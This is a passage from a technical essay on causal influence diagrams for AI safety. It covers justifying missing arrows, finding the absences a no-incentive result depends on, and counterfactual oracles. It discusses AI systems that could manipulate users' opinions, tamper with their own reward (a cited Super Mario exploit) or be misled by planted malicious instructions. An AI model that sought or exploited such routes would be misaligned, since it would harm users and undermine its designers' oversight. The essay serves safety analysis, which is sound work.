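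1. *Mapping.* The reviewer turns each study into a graph, with an arrow from the suspected cause to the outcome and arrows from each control variable to both. The reviewer then connects the control variables to each other. In the example, a hypothetical study controls for the adolescent's sex and use of other substances.
2. *Translation.* The reviewer checks each arrow in both directions. Does the cause come before the effect? Is the effect plausible? Does any theory support it? The last check is a thought experiment: if everyone in the study had one value of the cause, and then everyone had another, would the outcome differ? Arrows that survive go into an index.
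3. *Synthesis.* The reviewer copies the indexed arrows from all the studies into one graph. Pairs of variables that no single study had covered go through the same checks.
4. *Recombination.* The reviewer merges variables that describe much the same thing.

In the example, the timing check reverses the arrow from the adolescent's substance use to the parents' past drinking. Substance use is then on the path from the parents' drinking to the child's, so controlling for it would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The reviewer records every such choice in a decision log, which readers receive as an appendix.

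Ferguson and colleagues treat doubt as a reason to keep an arrow. The theory check never deletes anything, because an effect can exist even if no theory predicts it. Reviewers can mark arrows they have low confidence in and later check whether removing or reversing them changes the results.

Two of the other checks delete arrows too easily for incentive analysis. The plausibility check removes effects that the reviewer finds implausible, although the method's starting principle is to delete only what seems impossible. The thought experiment compares average outcomes, so it could miss an effect that helps some people and harms others. The proof of a no-incentive result requires the effect to be zero in every case. For an influence diagram, the better question is whether any change in the first variable could alter the second for anyone, with the other variables held fixed.

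Later users of these methods have not all kept the same default. *Systematic Review of Forensic Mental Health Patients on Conditional Discharge* connected all the exposures in its graphs and then removed arrows where no causal relationship was possible. *Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research* applied ESC-DAGs but took arrows from statistically significant findings. An arrow then needs evidence to be included, rather than to be removed, so a pair of variables starts without one if nobody has studied it or the studies were too small to detect an effect.

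### What time order can settle

Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, point out that any variable might cause any later variable but cannot cause an earlier one. An analyst with no theory of the subject can therefore use the order of events to decide where arrows may go. Someone who uses only this rule will draw every arrow that runs forwards in time.

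For an influence diagram, that full graph can rule out an instrumental control incentive only on variables that come before the decision. It has an arrow from the decision to each later variable and from each of those to utility, so it admits the incentive on all of them. The full graph also cannot be checked against data. Ellison and Rhoma note that data can conflict with a graph only if some possible arrows are missing, because missing arrows imply that certain variables should be statistically unrelated. Even when arrows are missing, agreement with the data does not prove that the graph is correct.

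Analysts who want a no-incentive result about anything downstream of the decision therefore need grounds for absence other than time.

### A procedure for influence diagrams

The following procedure combines these practices and adapts them to incentives. It is not a published method.

1. Put the variables in the order in which their values become fixed. If a variable matters at several times, make a separate copy for each.
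2. List every forward pair. With $n$ variables there are $n(n-1)/2$.
3. Draw the arrows that are known to exist.
4. For each remaining pair, look for a ground for leaving the arrow out, and write it down.
5. Draw every arrow that is left and mark it as doubtful. If it is an information link, test the diagram with and without it.

All the arrows point forwards in time, so they can't form a cycle. The incentive tests treat known and doubtful arrows alike, and the marks that distinguish them are for the reader of the results.

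There are four kinds of grounds for leaving out an arrow. Timing is the strongest, since an effect cannot come before its cause, and step 1 uses it to rule out all arrows that would point backward in time. Construction means that the system's design prevents the effect. For example, a program cannot respond to data it has no way to read. This ground is stronger when it rests on an access restriction than on a team's habit of not using a certain file.

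A test means that somebody changed the first variable, held the rest fixed, and saw no change in the second. This is weaker evidence than a positive result, which shows that the arrow exists, because it covers only the changes that somebody tried. Judgement means that a knowledgeable person can't think of a way for the effect to happen. It is the weakest ground, and the record should name the person and give the reason so that others can disagree.

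### The recommender example, pair by pair

The recommender example has seven variables, in this order: original opinion, profile, posts, later opinion, ratings, preference model and predicted clicks. They form 21 forward pairs. The basic diagram has 8 arrows, or 38% of the possible ones, so it is somewhat sparser than the median graph in the health review. Another 4 arrows are doubtful. For each of the other 9 pairs, the analyst needs a reason to leave out the arrow, and the table shows the kind of record an analyst might keep.

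| Arrow left out | Ground | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinion → posts | Construction | The profile is the system's only input |
| Original opinion → predicted clicks | Construction | Neither the reward formula nor the suspected evening adjustment reads it |
| Profile → later opinion | Judgement | The user never sees the profile, and the platform uses it only to choose posts |
| Profile → ratings | Construction | Every user gets the same blank rating form |
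| Profile → preference model | Construction | The training job has no permission to read the profile store |
| Profile → predicted clicks | Construction | Neither the formula nor the adjustment reads it |
| Posts → ratings | Judgement | The topics are fixed, so posts should affect scores only by changing opinions |
| Later opinion → preference model | Test | Engineers altered all records of the user's later behaviour except the ratings, retrained, and got the same model |
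| Ratings → predicted clicks | Construction | Neither the formula nor the adjustment reads them |

Writing the grounds down exposes assumptions that are easy to miss. Arrow a2, from ratings to the preference model, is doubtful because a retraining job may take in every record available for the user. Such a job might also take in the profile, so the arrow from the profile to the preference model can be left out only because of the access restriction, not because nobody intended to train on profiles.

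The entry for posts → ratings is the least secure. Posts might put a user in a bad mood, which could lower all the scores without changing the user's opinions about the topics. An analyst who finds this credible should move the arrow to the doubtful list and draw it.

With the 4 doubtful arrows added, the diagram has 12 arrows and admits an instrumental control incentive on four variables:

- later opinion, through posts → later opinion → predicted clicks;
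- ratings, through posts → later opinion → ratings → preference model → predicted clicks;
- preference model, through posts → preference model → predicted clicks;
- predicted clicks, which the designers intended.

In the basic diagram, only predicted clicks was on this list. With all four doubtful arrows drawn, the diagram still rules out an instrumental control incentive for original opinion and the profile, because both precede the decision. The full 21-arrow diagram would give the same results, so the nine recorded absences make no difference to instrumental control as long as all four doubtful arrows remain. This is the clearest example of the drawback of drawing doubtful arrows by default.

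An analyst who cares only about instrumental control needs to consider only the 10 pairs among posts and the four later variables. A path from the decision never passes through a variable that precedes the decision, so arrows out of those earlier variables don't affect this test. Only three of the 10 pairs are on the list of asserted absences: posts → ratings, later opinion → preference model, and ratings → predicted clicks. The other three incentive tests can depend on any of the 21 pairs, because they also involve information that reaches the decision from earlier variables.

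The engineers could also look for missing arrows by experiment. The platform could choose posts at random for some users, then compare the preference models it trains for users who saw different posts. A systematic difference would show that some route leads from posts to the model, but not whether that route is c or one that runs through later opinion. Finding no difference would not rule out a small effect.

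### How much the design settles

Drawing arrows by default makes particular sense in epidemiology, where researchers often know little about the processes they study. Someone who analyses an AI system may know much more. Everitt and colleagues point out that the causal relationships in such a system often follow from design choices. In their 2019 preprint, they add that people who train a system know what information it has access to, and that the rough structure of an interaction is often known even when the exact relationships aren't. Ellison and Rhoma urge humility about causal mechanisms in most real-world systems, "except perhaps" those that people designed or that follow established physical laws.

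The table supports this up to a point. Six of the nine absences rest on construction, a ground an epidemiologist would seldom have. But the two that rest on judgement involve how a user thinks and behaves, which no engineer designed. Three of the four doubtful arrows also come from things people designed: the retraining job, the evening adjustment and the logging code. The analyst is unsure about them because systems change and no one person knows every part.

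The analyst can often resolve doubts of this sort easily by reading the code, checking the dates in the training data, or asking the engineers. The argument from design choices therefore gives good reason to expect that many doubtful arrows won't stay doubtful for long, but it doesn't justify leaving them out before anyone has checked.

In the 2019 preprint, Everitt and colleagues also give a warning that limits the argument: in many cases the model only approximates reality, so an agent may be able to influence things its designers thought it could not. They cite a demonstration that certain sequences of moves in a Super Mario game can make it run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to change its own reward. Even designers who know a game's rules may not know everything a player can do to it.

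When an analyst leaves out an arrow because of how the system was built, the justification should therefore describe what the system can do, not only what its builders intended. This matters most where the system would benefit from breaking the assumption, and value of control helps to find these cases. The basic recommender diagram admits value of control on the preference model but no instrumental control incentive, because no path leads from posts to the preference model. A recommender that found such a path might be able to use it to raise its reward. Arrow c would be such a path, so the analyst should be especially cautious about declaring it absent.

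### Diagrams that language models draw

Language models can now draw causal influence diagrams. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability to make AI agents act more safely. Given a task and a list of possible actions, a language model builds a diagram one node and one arrow at a time. A program converts the diagram to text and adds it to the agent's instructions, and the agent uses it to reason about the consequences of its actions before choosing one. After each step, the model can add to the diagram or revise it based on what has happened.

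On a benchmark of mobile phone tasks, an agent refused 80% of the risky tasks when its diagram was revised, compared with 37% when the first diagram stayed fixed. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the messages turn out to be about planning a theft, a risk the first diagram did not cover. On a benchmark of harmful code, where the danger is visible from the start, revision raised the refusal rate by only half a percentage point. These results show that a first diagram can leave out something important, but they measure the agent's behaviour, not whether the arrows are correct.

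The method includes an automatic check for cycles, disconnected parts and other structural problems. This check can't show that an arrow is wrongly missing. Deleting an arrow from an acyclic graph leaves it acyclic, and the check for disconnected parts detects a deletion only if it splits the graph. The basic recommender diagram and the version with all four doubtful arrows are both acyclic and connected, so each would pass both checks.

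The prompts don't fill this gap. The model is prompted to explain the arrows it draws, but not to justify the ones it leaves out. When revising, it is told to make as few changes as possible and add only specific information about risks. This is reasonable for Hahm and colleagues' purpose, since the agent uses the diagram as a guide to possible harms, not to prove that an incentive is absent. The diagram is also open to manipulation. Two of the four models tested sometimes added incorrect nodes after reading malicious instructions planted in the agent's environment.

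A language model could be more useful for the default rule if the analyst gave it the complete list of forward pairs. The largest graph in the health review had 28 variables, and so 378 pairs, which few people would check carefully. For each pair, the model would try to describe how the first variable could directly affect the second. A credible description is enough to make the arrow doubtful, so the analyst draws it unless there is a stronger ground for excluding it. If the model doesn't produce one, the analyst has only a judgement that the arrow is absent, and should record the absence as a judgement.

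## Stating a no-incentive result with the absences it depends on

With all four doubtful arrows drawn, the recommender diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on later opinion, so the analyst can no longer report that the system has nothing to gain from changing its users' views. The analyst can instead keep the sparser diagram and report that the system has no such incentive, provided that certain arrows are absent. The platform's engineers then know what to check, and readers can still work out that the fullest diagram admits the incentive.

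Finding the right list of missing arrows is difficult. Engineers waste time on absences that make no difference if the list is too long, and the result looks safer than it is if the list is too short. Causal inference has two methods for finding such lists, one that changes a graph one step at a time and one that looks for sets of assumptions. The method below adapts them to incentives and has not been published.

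### Changing one arrow at a time

*DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)* (Haber, Wood and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-step method for listing the assumptions behind a causal graph.

1. *Reconstruct the root graph.* This is the graph that the statistical analysis implies. It contains the exposure, the outcome and the variables that the researchers adjusted for, even if the figure in their article shows something else.
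2. *Make one change.* An "exclusion" branch adds a connection between two variables, which can be an arrow in either direction or a hidden common cause. A "misdirection" branch reverses an existing arrow, along with any neighbouring arrows that must also turn to give a valid graph.
3. *Decide whether to keep the branch.* The new graph must be acyclic, and the change must matter. It matters if the researchers would now need to adjust for different variables, or if the number of causal paths from exposure to outcome has changed.
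4. *Make a checklist.* Each remaining branch is an assumption that the researchers must justify, by showing that the alternative is impossible or negligible.

Their simplest example has an exposure, an outcome and one measured common cause of both, and it produces five branches. Two branches add a hidden common cause of the exposure and outcome, which the researchers know about in one branch but not in the other. In the third, the outcome causes the exposure. In the fourth, the supposed common cause lies on the path between exposure and outcome, and in the fifth, it is an effect of both.

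The third step also removes harmless alternatives. For example, some studies estimate an effect with an instrumental variable, which influences the exposure and is connected to the outcome only through it. A hidden common cause of exposure and outcome doesn't invalidate such a study, so it isn't on the checklist. The checklist does include a direct effect of the instrument on the outcome, which would invalidate the study.

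Haber and colleagues change who has to argue for a graph's assumptions, without adding new ones. Readers usually accept a graph unless they can find a fault in it, whereas under this procedure the graph counts as invalid until the researchers have defended every item. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for data-science agents, has a similar asymmetry in its prompts, under which an auditor accepts a drawn arrow if any mechanism, however weak, could produce it, but treats a plausible effect between two unconnected variables as a violation.

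The *CausalDS* prompts also grade missing arrows by how hard a direct effect would be to avoid. The middle grade covers plausible effects that a sensible choice of measurement can remove, for example by fixing the date of an exposure. Arrow a1, from later opinion to ratings, fits that grade. If the platform defines ratings as the scores a user gave before the first recommendation, a1 is absent by definition.

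One objection to DAGWOOD is that its checklist soon becomes unwieldy. Haber and colleagues reply that this is "in some sense, the point", because the list only displays assumptions that the graph already contained. They concede that a list may be more practical than a picture when there are many assumptions. This is a fair defence of the method, but the checklist doesn't help if nobody finishes reading it. For incentives, much of the list is irrelevant to any one result.

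When applying the procedure to an instrumental control incentive, the analyst keeps each branch that admits the incentive. Hidden common causes cannot affect this test, and the time order of the variables fixes the direction of every arrow. In the recommender example, 8 of the 21 forward pairs already have arrows, which leaves 13 arrows that could be added. Only two of these would create an incentive on later opinion: arrow b, from later opinion to predicted clicks, and an arrow from later opinion to the preference model. The engineers' retraining test already gives a reason to leave out the second, so b is the only doubtful arrow on the checklist.

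That checklist omits a1 and a2, which create the incentive only when both are present, through the path posts → later opinion → ratings → preference model → predicted clicks. A team that worked from the checklist could remove the evening adjustment behind arrow b and leave this path open.

An analyst will not find the missing pair by repeating the procedure. Haber and colleagues suggest that an analyst who finds a branch credible should make it the new root and generate new branches. But a1 and a2 each fail the third step on their own, so neither becomes a root.

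Adding detail to a diagram can also make a one-step checklist less complete. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that a modeller can often leave out an intermediate variable without making the diagram inaccurate. If the recommender diagram had no ratings variable, a1 and a2 would merge into a single arrow from later opinion to the preference model, and a one-step search would find it.

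### Which assumptions a claim needs

Pearl (2004), in *Robustness of Causal Claims*, looks for sets of assumptions instead of single ones. A set is sufficient if it lets researchers calculate the quantity they want from data, and minimal if dropping any assumption would make it insufficient. A quantity with several minimal sufficient sets is more robust because researchers can still calculate it if some assumptions fail, as long as one set holds.

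His example is a chain of three measured variables, $x \to y \to z$, with linear effects. $\beta$ is the effect of $x$ on $y$, and $\gamma$ is the effect of $y$ on $z$. The order of the variables is known. The remaining assumptions are that no two variables share a hidden cause and that $x$ has no direct effect on $z$.

The estimate of $\beta$ rests on a single minimal set, which says that $x$ and $y$ share no hidden cause. If they do share one, the estimate is wrong, and measuring $z$ does not help because $z$ gives only noisy information about $y$. The estimate of $\gamma$ has three minimal sets:

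| Minimal set of assumptions for $\gamma$ | Calculation |
|---|---|
| No hidden cause of $y$ and $z$; no hidden cause of $x$ and $y$ | Regress $z$ on $y$, controlling for $x$ |
| No hidden cause of $y$ and $z$; no hidden cause of $x$ and $z$ | Regress $z$ on $y$, controlling for $x$ |
| No hidden cause of $x$ and $z$; no direct effect of $x$ on $z$ | Divide the slope of $z$ on $x$ by the slope of $y$ on $x$ |

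The table omits the obvious calculation, a regression of $z$ on $y$ alone. That regression gives the right answer only under a larger set of assumptions, and whenever it does, both calculations in the table are right too. Someone reporting an incentive result can also assume more than necessary. "No incentive on later opinion, provided that a1, a2, b and c are all absent" is true, but the result doesn't require all four absences.

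Pearl also calls an assumption relevant to a claim if adding it to some insufficient set of assumptions makes that set sufficient. He proves that the relevant assumptions are exactly those that belong to at least one minimal set. A stricter definition that counted only assumptions the claim cannot do without would leave $\gamma$ with no relevant assumptions, because each one in the table is missing from at least one set.

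His proof relies on the fact that dropping an assumption never lets researchers conclude more. The same reasoning applies to incentives, because dropping the assumption that an arrow is absent means drawing that arrow, and drawing an arrow never rules out an instrumental control incentive that the diagram already admitted.

When two minimal sets give different formulas for $\gamma$, researchers can compare the results, and agreement is evidence that both are right. This check isn't available for no-incentive results, because two sets of absences that each exclude an incentive lead to the same conclusion whether or not the arrows are really absent. Having two sets lets the analyst choose which to verify, but it adds no evidence for the conclusion.

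### Overturning sets and sufficient absence sets

An overturning set is a set of doubtful arrows whose joint presence would defeat a no-incentive result, with no arrow to spare. To find the overturning sets for an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Draw all the doubtful arrows.
2. List every directed path from the decision through $X$ to the utility.
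3. Write down the doubtful arrows on each path. If a path has none, the incentive is already admitted and there is no result to report.
4. Delete any set that contains another set on the list.

Two such paths run through later opinion. The path posts → later opinion → predicted clicks contains one doubtful arrow, b. The longer path, through ratings and the preference model, contains two, a1 and a2. The overturning sets are therefore {b} and {a1, a2}. Arrow c, from posts to the preference model, is irrelevant because it lies on neither path.

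The result holds if at least one arrow is absent from every overturning set. A set of absences that guarantees this is a sufficient absence set, and the useful ones are minimal. For later opinion they are {b, a1} and {b, a2}. In logical notation, where $\neg$ means "is absent", the condition is

$$\neg b \land (\neg a_1 \lor \neg a_2).$$

To see why this works in general, let $G$ be the diagram without the doubtful arrows, $A$ the set of doubtful arrows and $H$ the set of arrows assumed absent. The true diagram is then $G \cup S$ for some $S \subseteq A \setminus H$. Suppose $H$ includes an arrow from every overturning set. If $G \cup S$ admitted the incentive, we could remove arrows from $S$ until removing any remaining arrow would eliminate the incentive. The remaining arrows would form an overturning set with no arrow in $H$, which contradicts the choice of $H$. Conversely, if $H$ contains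 no arrow from some overturning set $O$, the diagram $G \cup O$ is consistent with the assumed absences but admits the incentive.

The four doubtful arrows give 16 possible diagrams. The condition holds in six of them, and the other ten admit the incentive on later opinion. Requiring all four arrows to be absent would cover only one diagram. A checklist that mentioned only b would cover eight, and two of those eight contain both a1 and a2 and so admit the incentive. (These counts say nothing about how likely each diagram is.)

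Each variable needs its own list. With the same four doubtful arrows, the results for instrumental control are as follows.

| Variable | Overturning sets | Minimal sufficient absence sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinion, profile | None | No doubtful absence needed |
| Later opinion | {b}, {a1, a2} | {b, a1}, {b, a2} |
| Ratings | {a1, a2} | {a1}, {a2} |
| Preference model | {c}, {a1, a2} | {c, a1}, {c, a2} |

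To rule out the incentive on all of these variables together, the platform needs b, c and either a1 or a2 to be absent.

The absences the analyst has already justified may also be wrong. Repeating the search with all 13 undrawn arrows gives two more overturning sets for later opinion. One is the arrow from later opinion to the preference model, and the other is a1 together with an arrow from ratings to predicted clicks. So the result depends on five of the 13 absences. This entry can leave out the other eight, which partly answers the complaint about unwieldy lists.

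The larger search also shows that relying on the absence of a2 to close the ratings route requires a further assumption, that the ratings don't reach the reward by any other route. If a1 is absent, nothing that happens to the ratings afterwards matters. But a2 may be easier to remove, because the engineers could stop the retraining job from reading ratings. To remove a1, they would have to stop collecting ratings once recommendations begin, or split the ratings by date.

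In a large diagram, there can be far more sufficient sets than overturning sets. Ten separate routes with two doubtful arrows each have ten overturning sets but 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, because the absence of either arrow is enough to break a route. In such cases, a report should list the overturning sets and say that the no-incentive result requires at least one arrow from each to be absent.

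Software can still find the smallest number of absences that would exclude the incentive. Either every path from the decision to $X$ or every path from $X$ to the utility has to be cut, so the answer is the size of the smaller cut. Drawn arrows can't be cut. Causal Map's *Robustness* describes the same minimum-cut calculation for evaluators, who use it to count how many causal claims would have to fail before no path remained between a cause and an outcome. Evaluators welcome a high number because it means the evidence for an influence is robust, but for someone hoping to exclude an incentive, it means more arrows have to be absent.

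The same method works for the other three incentives as long as no doubtful arrow enters the decision. Doubtful arrows into the decision, called information links, need a different kind of condition because adding one can remove an incentive. In the fitness-tracker example, the system can gain from better firmware only if it sees the step count and not the user's physical activity. If both links are in doubt, the condition for no incentive is that the step-count link is absent *or* the activity link is present. A list of only absences cannot express that, so the analyst should report which combinations of links exclude the incentive.

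### The absences behind the counterfactual oracle

Published safety designs also depend on missing arrows. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. If its reward depends on whether its answers come true, it may have an incentive to influence events through those answers. For example, a trusted oracle may cause a company's bankruptcy by predicting it.

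*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the counterfactual oracle as a remedy. This is the two-mode design from the earlier example, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On these rare, random occasions, called "erasures", an automated system scores the answer against the outcome. The reward is $I_E\,S(F, o)$, where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and $S$ scores the answer $o$ against the true value $F$. With a suitable scoring rule, the best answer is the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer.

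The no-incentive result depends on there being no path answer → world state → reward. Everitt and colleagues draw a separate diagram for each of the two modes, showing which missing arrow the result relies on in that mode.

| Mode | Part of the path that remains | Absence it relies on | What could restore the missing arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the answer | Answer → world state | World state → reward | Reward that the oracle can still collect later |
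| Erasure | World state → reward | Answer → world state | A person or program that acts on the hidden answer |

Together, the two arrows would overturn the no-incentive result. Both exist in the complete system, but at different times, so the result holds only if they never occur in the same episode. A report should state which arrow is absent in each mode, because neither is absent in every mode.

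The design sets the reward to zero in the first mode, but training must also give the oracle no credit for rewards in later episodes. Otherwise, an answer that someone reads today could change the world in ways that increase those later rewards. In the erasure mode, the scoring system still has to process the hidden answer, and Armstrong and O'Rourke state the condition that nothing can manipulate this system. The diagrams also leave out an arrow from the answer to the random draw. An oracle that could affect the draw might have an incentive to do so, since it gets a reward only when its answer is erased.

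Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second answer. The first oracle's no-incentive result still holds because its answer has no path to the world, but that answer no longer predicts what the questioner wanted to know. If both oracles are copies of a system that values both rewards, the no-incentive result also fails, because the second answer can influence the world that determines the first reward.

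Even if every missing arrow is truly absent, an oracle's answers may be inaccurate once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When someone read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The oracle's error fell to zero in erasures, when no one read the prediction, but not when predictions were published. For a company that would have made 6, it learned to predict 6, and publication raised the profit to 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate when published, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but the oracle had no incentive to make it.

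Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, bases an objection on this gap. Anyone who asks a question intends to read the reply, so a prediction that assumes nobody reads it describes a situation the asker does not expect to be in. If the asker instead requests a prediction that remains true after publication, there are often several valid answers, and an oracle that can choose among them has some power over events. Heitzig proposes reporting a range fixed by a rule in advance. The objection concerns how useful the counterfactual answers are and does not show that either absence in the table fails to hold.

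Everitt, Kumar and colleagues also draw the counterfactual oracle as a single diagram with two copies of the world state, one actual and one counterfactual, in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy. This diagram shows both missing arrows, the one from the actual world to the reward and the one from the answer to the counterfactual world. It is easier to read than two diagrams, but the developer still needs erasures to observe what happens when nobody reads the answer.

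### An objection that a list of absences only partly answers

The recommender's reward is also counterfactual, because it depends on how a user with the original opinions would click. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that such designs can fail even when the diagram shows no incentive.

Their example is a mobile game that chooses an opponent for each new player and earns money when players buy weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may overrate that weapon and buy it. To discourage this, the designers reward the matching system for the purchases it predicts the player would make based on their original ranking of the weapons.

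Suppose first that the system chooses between an opponent with a plain sword and one with a flashy sword that works just as well. The player learns the same thing about sword fighting from either opponent, but only the flashy one distorts the ranking. Restoring the original ranking removes the system's reason to choose the flashy opponent.

Suppose the opponent carries a mace instead of the flashy sword. Seeing it changes the player's ranking and also teaches the player how to use a mace. The system never observes anyone who has learned to use a mace but kept the original ranking, so two explanations fit its data equally well: players buy maces because they rank them higher, or because they know how to use them. If the system learns the second explanation, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its predictions of mace sales, and it keeps choosing the same opponent.

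Rare exceptions in the data may not solve the problem. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then base its treatment of all players on this one artist.

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, identify a related problem in their plan for a "Scientist AI", which would make predictions without pursuing goals. They suggest asking it what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world. But if a hypothetical contradicts the training data, any probability may appear valid. Here the arrow from answer to world is missing only in the wording of the question, whereas an erasure removes it.

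Would a list of absences have exposed the problem in the game? The relevant diagram has arrows from the choice of opponent to the new ranking and to the player's knowledge, and from knowledge and the original ranking to predicted purchases. The no-incentive result for the new ranking relies on two absences:

- *New ranking → predicted purchases.* This holds by construction, because the prediction uses the original ranking.
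- *New ranking → knowledge.* This is doubtful, because a player who comes to admire maces may practise with them.

If the arrow from new ranking to knowledge exists, it completes a path from the choice of opponent through the new ranking to predicted purchases. The mistaken assumption that this arrow is absent would then already be on the list.

But Armstrong and Gorman's example doesn't need that arrow. In a single match, the opponent can change ranking and knowledge separately. Both absences then hold and the no-incentive result is correct, yet the system still pushes the mace. It does so because it has an incentive to change the player's knowledge, an incentive the diagram admits, and the distorted ranking is a side effect. Carey and colleagues' warning about proxies describes this situation.

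The remedy is to report the incentives that remain as well as the absences the result needs. For the game, the analyst would report that the system has no incentive to control the ranking but may have one to control knowledge, and that the same choice of opponent changes both. This is possible only if the diagram includes knowledge. In Armstrong and Gorman's first, simpler diagram, the arrow from the decision to predicted purchases includes the effect of knowledge without showing it. A commenter on the post calls this a general failure mode, in which an arrow hides a variable the system has an incentive to control, and notes that the post does not dispute the graphical test itself.

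In the same discussion, someone replying for the paper's team agreed that a system may influence a variable without having an incentive to control it. The team had renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the system could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. His criticism does not refute the theorem, but it does invalidate the inference from "no incentive to change opinions" to "will not manipulate opinions".

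Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), added two points in the comments. The first is that the refined game diagram also omits an arrow. An opponent who steals all of a player's possessions would increase purchases without affecting ranking or knowledge first, because the player would need replacements. This arrow is irrelevant to the result for ranking, just as c is irrelevant to later opinion, but it matters for a full account of how the system can raise sales.

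Holtman also points out that designers could treat knowledge the same way as the ranking, and then do the same for any further variable they identified. Each step would weaken the system's ability to increase purchases. If the aim is to weaken that ability, he notes, choosing opponents at random would be simpler. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops the general idea by training an agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through a "delicate" part of the world. The designers still have to know which paths pass through that part.

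### A model report entry

No published reporting standard appears to exist for causal influence diagrams or incentive results. In their 2019 preprint, Everitt and colleagues list the need to know the diagram as a limitation and hope that later work will provide more systematic modelling principles. Hahm and colleagues argue that an explicit diagram lets outsiders verify an agent's decision process, but outsiders can verify the missing arrows only if somebody tells them which ones matter.

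The closest model is the "claim–assumption matrix" in *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry* (2026), a paper from another field. The matrix has four columns, which list the claim, the assumptions it needs, the evidence for them, and what failure would look like. One row gives how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away the estimated effect. For an incentive result, the assumptions column would list the absences, the evidence column would give the grounds for each one, and the failure column would list the overturning sets.

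An entry for the recommender's result on later opinion could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | No instrumental control incentive on later opinion, provided that b is absent and that a1 or a2 is absent |
| Diagram | Seven variables in time order, with 8 drawn arrows; the decision is posts and the utility is predicted clicks |
| Test used | Search for a directed path from posts through later opinion to predicted clicks, with all doubtful arrows drawn |
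| Overturning sets | {b}; {a1, a2} |
| Sufficient absence sets | {b, a1}; {b, a2} |
| Doubtful absence b | To check: does the evening adjustment use clicks made after the recommendations? |
| Doubtful absence a1 | To check: do any ratings date from after the first recommendation? |
| Doubtful absence a2 | To check: does the retraining job read the ratings? |
| Doubtful but irrelevant | c, posts → preference model |
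| Asserted: later opinion → preference model | Absent by test: engineers altered all records of later behaviour except the ratings, retrained, and got the same model |
| Asserted: ratings → predicted clicks | Absent by construction: neither the reward formula nor the adjustment reads the ratings; not needed if a1 is absent |
| Incentives that remain | Predicted clicks, as intended; also the preference model if c is present |
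| Side effects | Posts may still change opinions |

The entry should give the date and the system version, because a new retraining job could add a missing arrow. It could also give a probability that each doubtful arrow is absent, if the analyst has some basis for one.

Evidence about a single arrow changes which absences the result depends on. If the engineers remove the evening adjustment and confirm that b is gone, the only remaining overturning set is {a1, a2}. If they then find ratings from after the first recommendation, a1 is present and the result depends only on a2 being absent. If the retraining job also reads those ratings, the diagram admits the incentive and the analyst must withdraw the result.

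## Putting probabilities on doubtful arrows

The recommender has no instrumental control incentive on later opinion if b is absent and either a1 or a2 is absent. The platform's managers will want to know how likely that is. An analyst who can give a probability for each doubtful arrow can combine them into a probability that the no-incentive result holds.

The closest published method comes from causal inference. The paper describing it does not apply it to incentives, so the steps for doing that are below.

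### Two problems about an uncertain graph

Akbari, Jamshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Effect Identification in Uncertain Causal Networks*, start from a graph in which every connection has a probability of existing. They want to know whether an effect is identifiable, meaning that researchers could calculate it from observational data alone. Deleting connections never makes an identifiable effect unidentifiable, and a formula that is valid in a graph stays valid after deletions. They pose two problems:

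1. Find the most probable single graph in which the effect is identifiable.
2. Find the graph in which the effect is identifiable and which has the highest total probability, counting the graph itself and every graph that deletions can produce from it.

Their worked example shows that the answers can differ. It has three uncertain connections, with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The effect is identifiable if the 0.9 connection is absent, and also if both 0.7 connections are absent. One candidate graph keeps the two 0.7 connections and has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049. The other keeps only the 0.9 connection and has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081, so it is the answer to the first problem.

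But the first candidate's formula works whenever the 0.9 connection is absent, whether or not the other two exist, and that has probability 0.10. The second candidate's formula works only if both 0.7 connections are absent, which has probability 0.09. The first candidate is therefore the better answer to the second problem.

Both problems amount to deleting connections as cheaply as possible until the effect is identifiable. If the connections are independent and connection $e$ has probability $p_e$, the cost of deleting it in the second problem is

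$$w_e = -\ln(1-p_e).$$

Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of absence, so the set of deletions with the lowest total cost is the most probable set of absences. In the first problem, the cost is $\ln\frac{p_e}{1-p_e}$, or zero if $p_e$ is below one half. Akbari and colleagues prove that finding a minimum-cost set of deletions is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every graph unless P = NP.

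On random graphs, the approximate methods found solutions close to optimal wherever the exact methods finished. On denser graphs, the exact methods exceeded a three-minute limit at only 20 variables, while the fastest approximations took under half a second at 250. Results on four real-world graphs varied. One needed no deletions, but in a psychology graph the best solution found was only 16% as probable as the original graph. The probabilities were random numbers standing in for expert opinion, so the experiments test only the algorithms.

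### Why the incentive version is easier

An analyst reporting a no-incentive result needs to solve something like the second problem, because the result holds as long as enough arrows are absent, even if the exact diagram is wrong.

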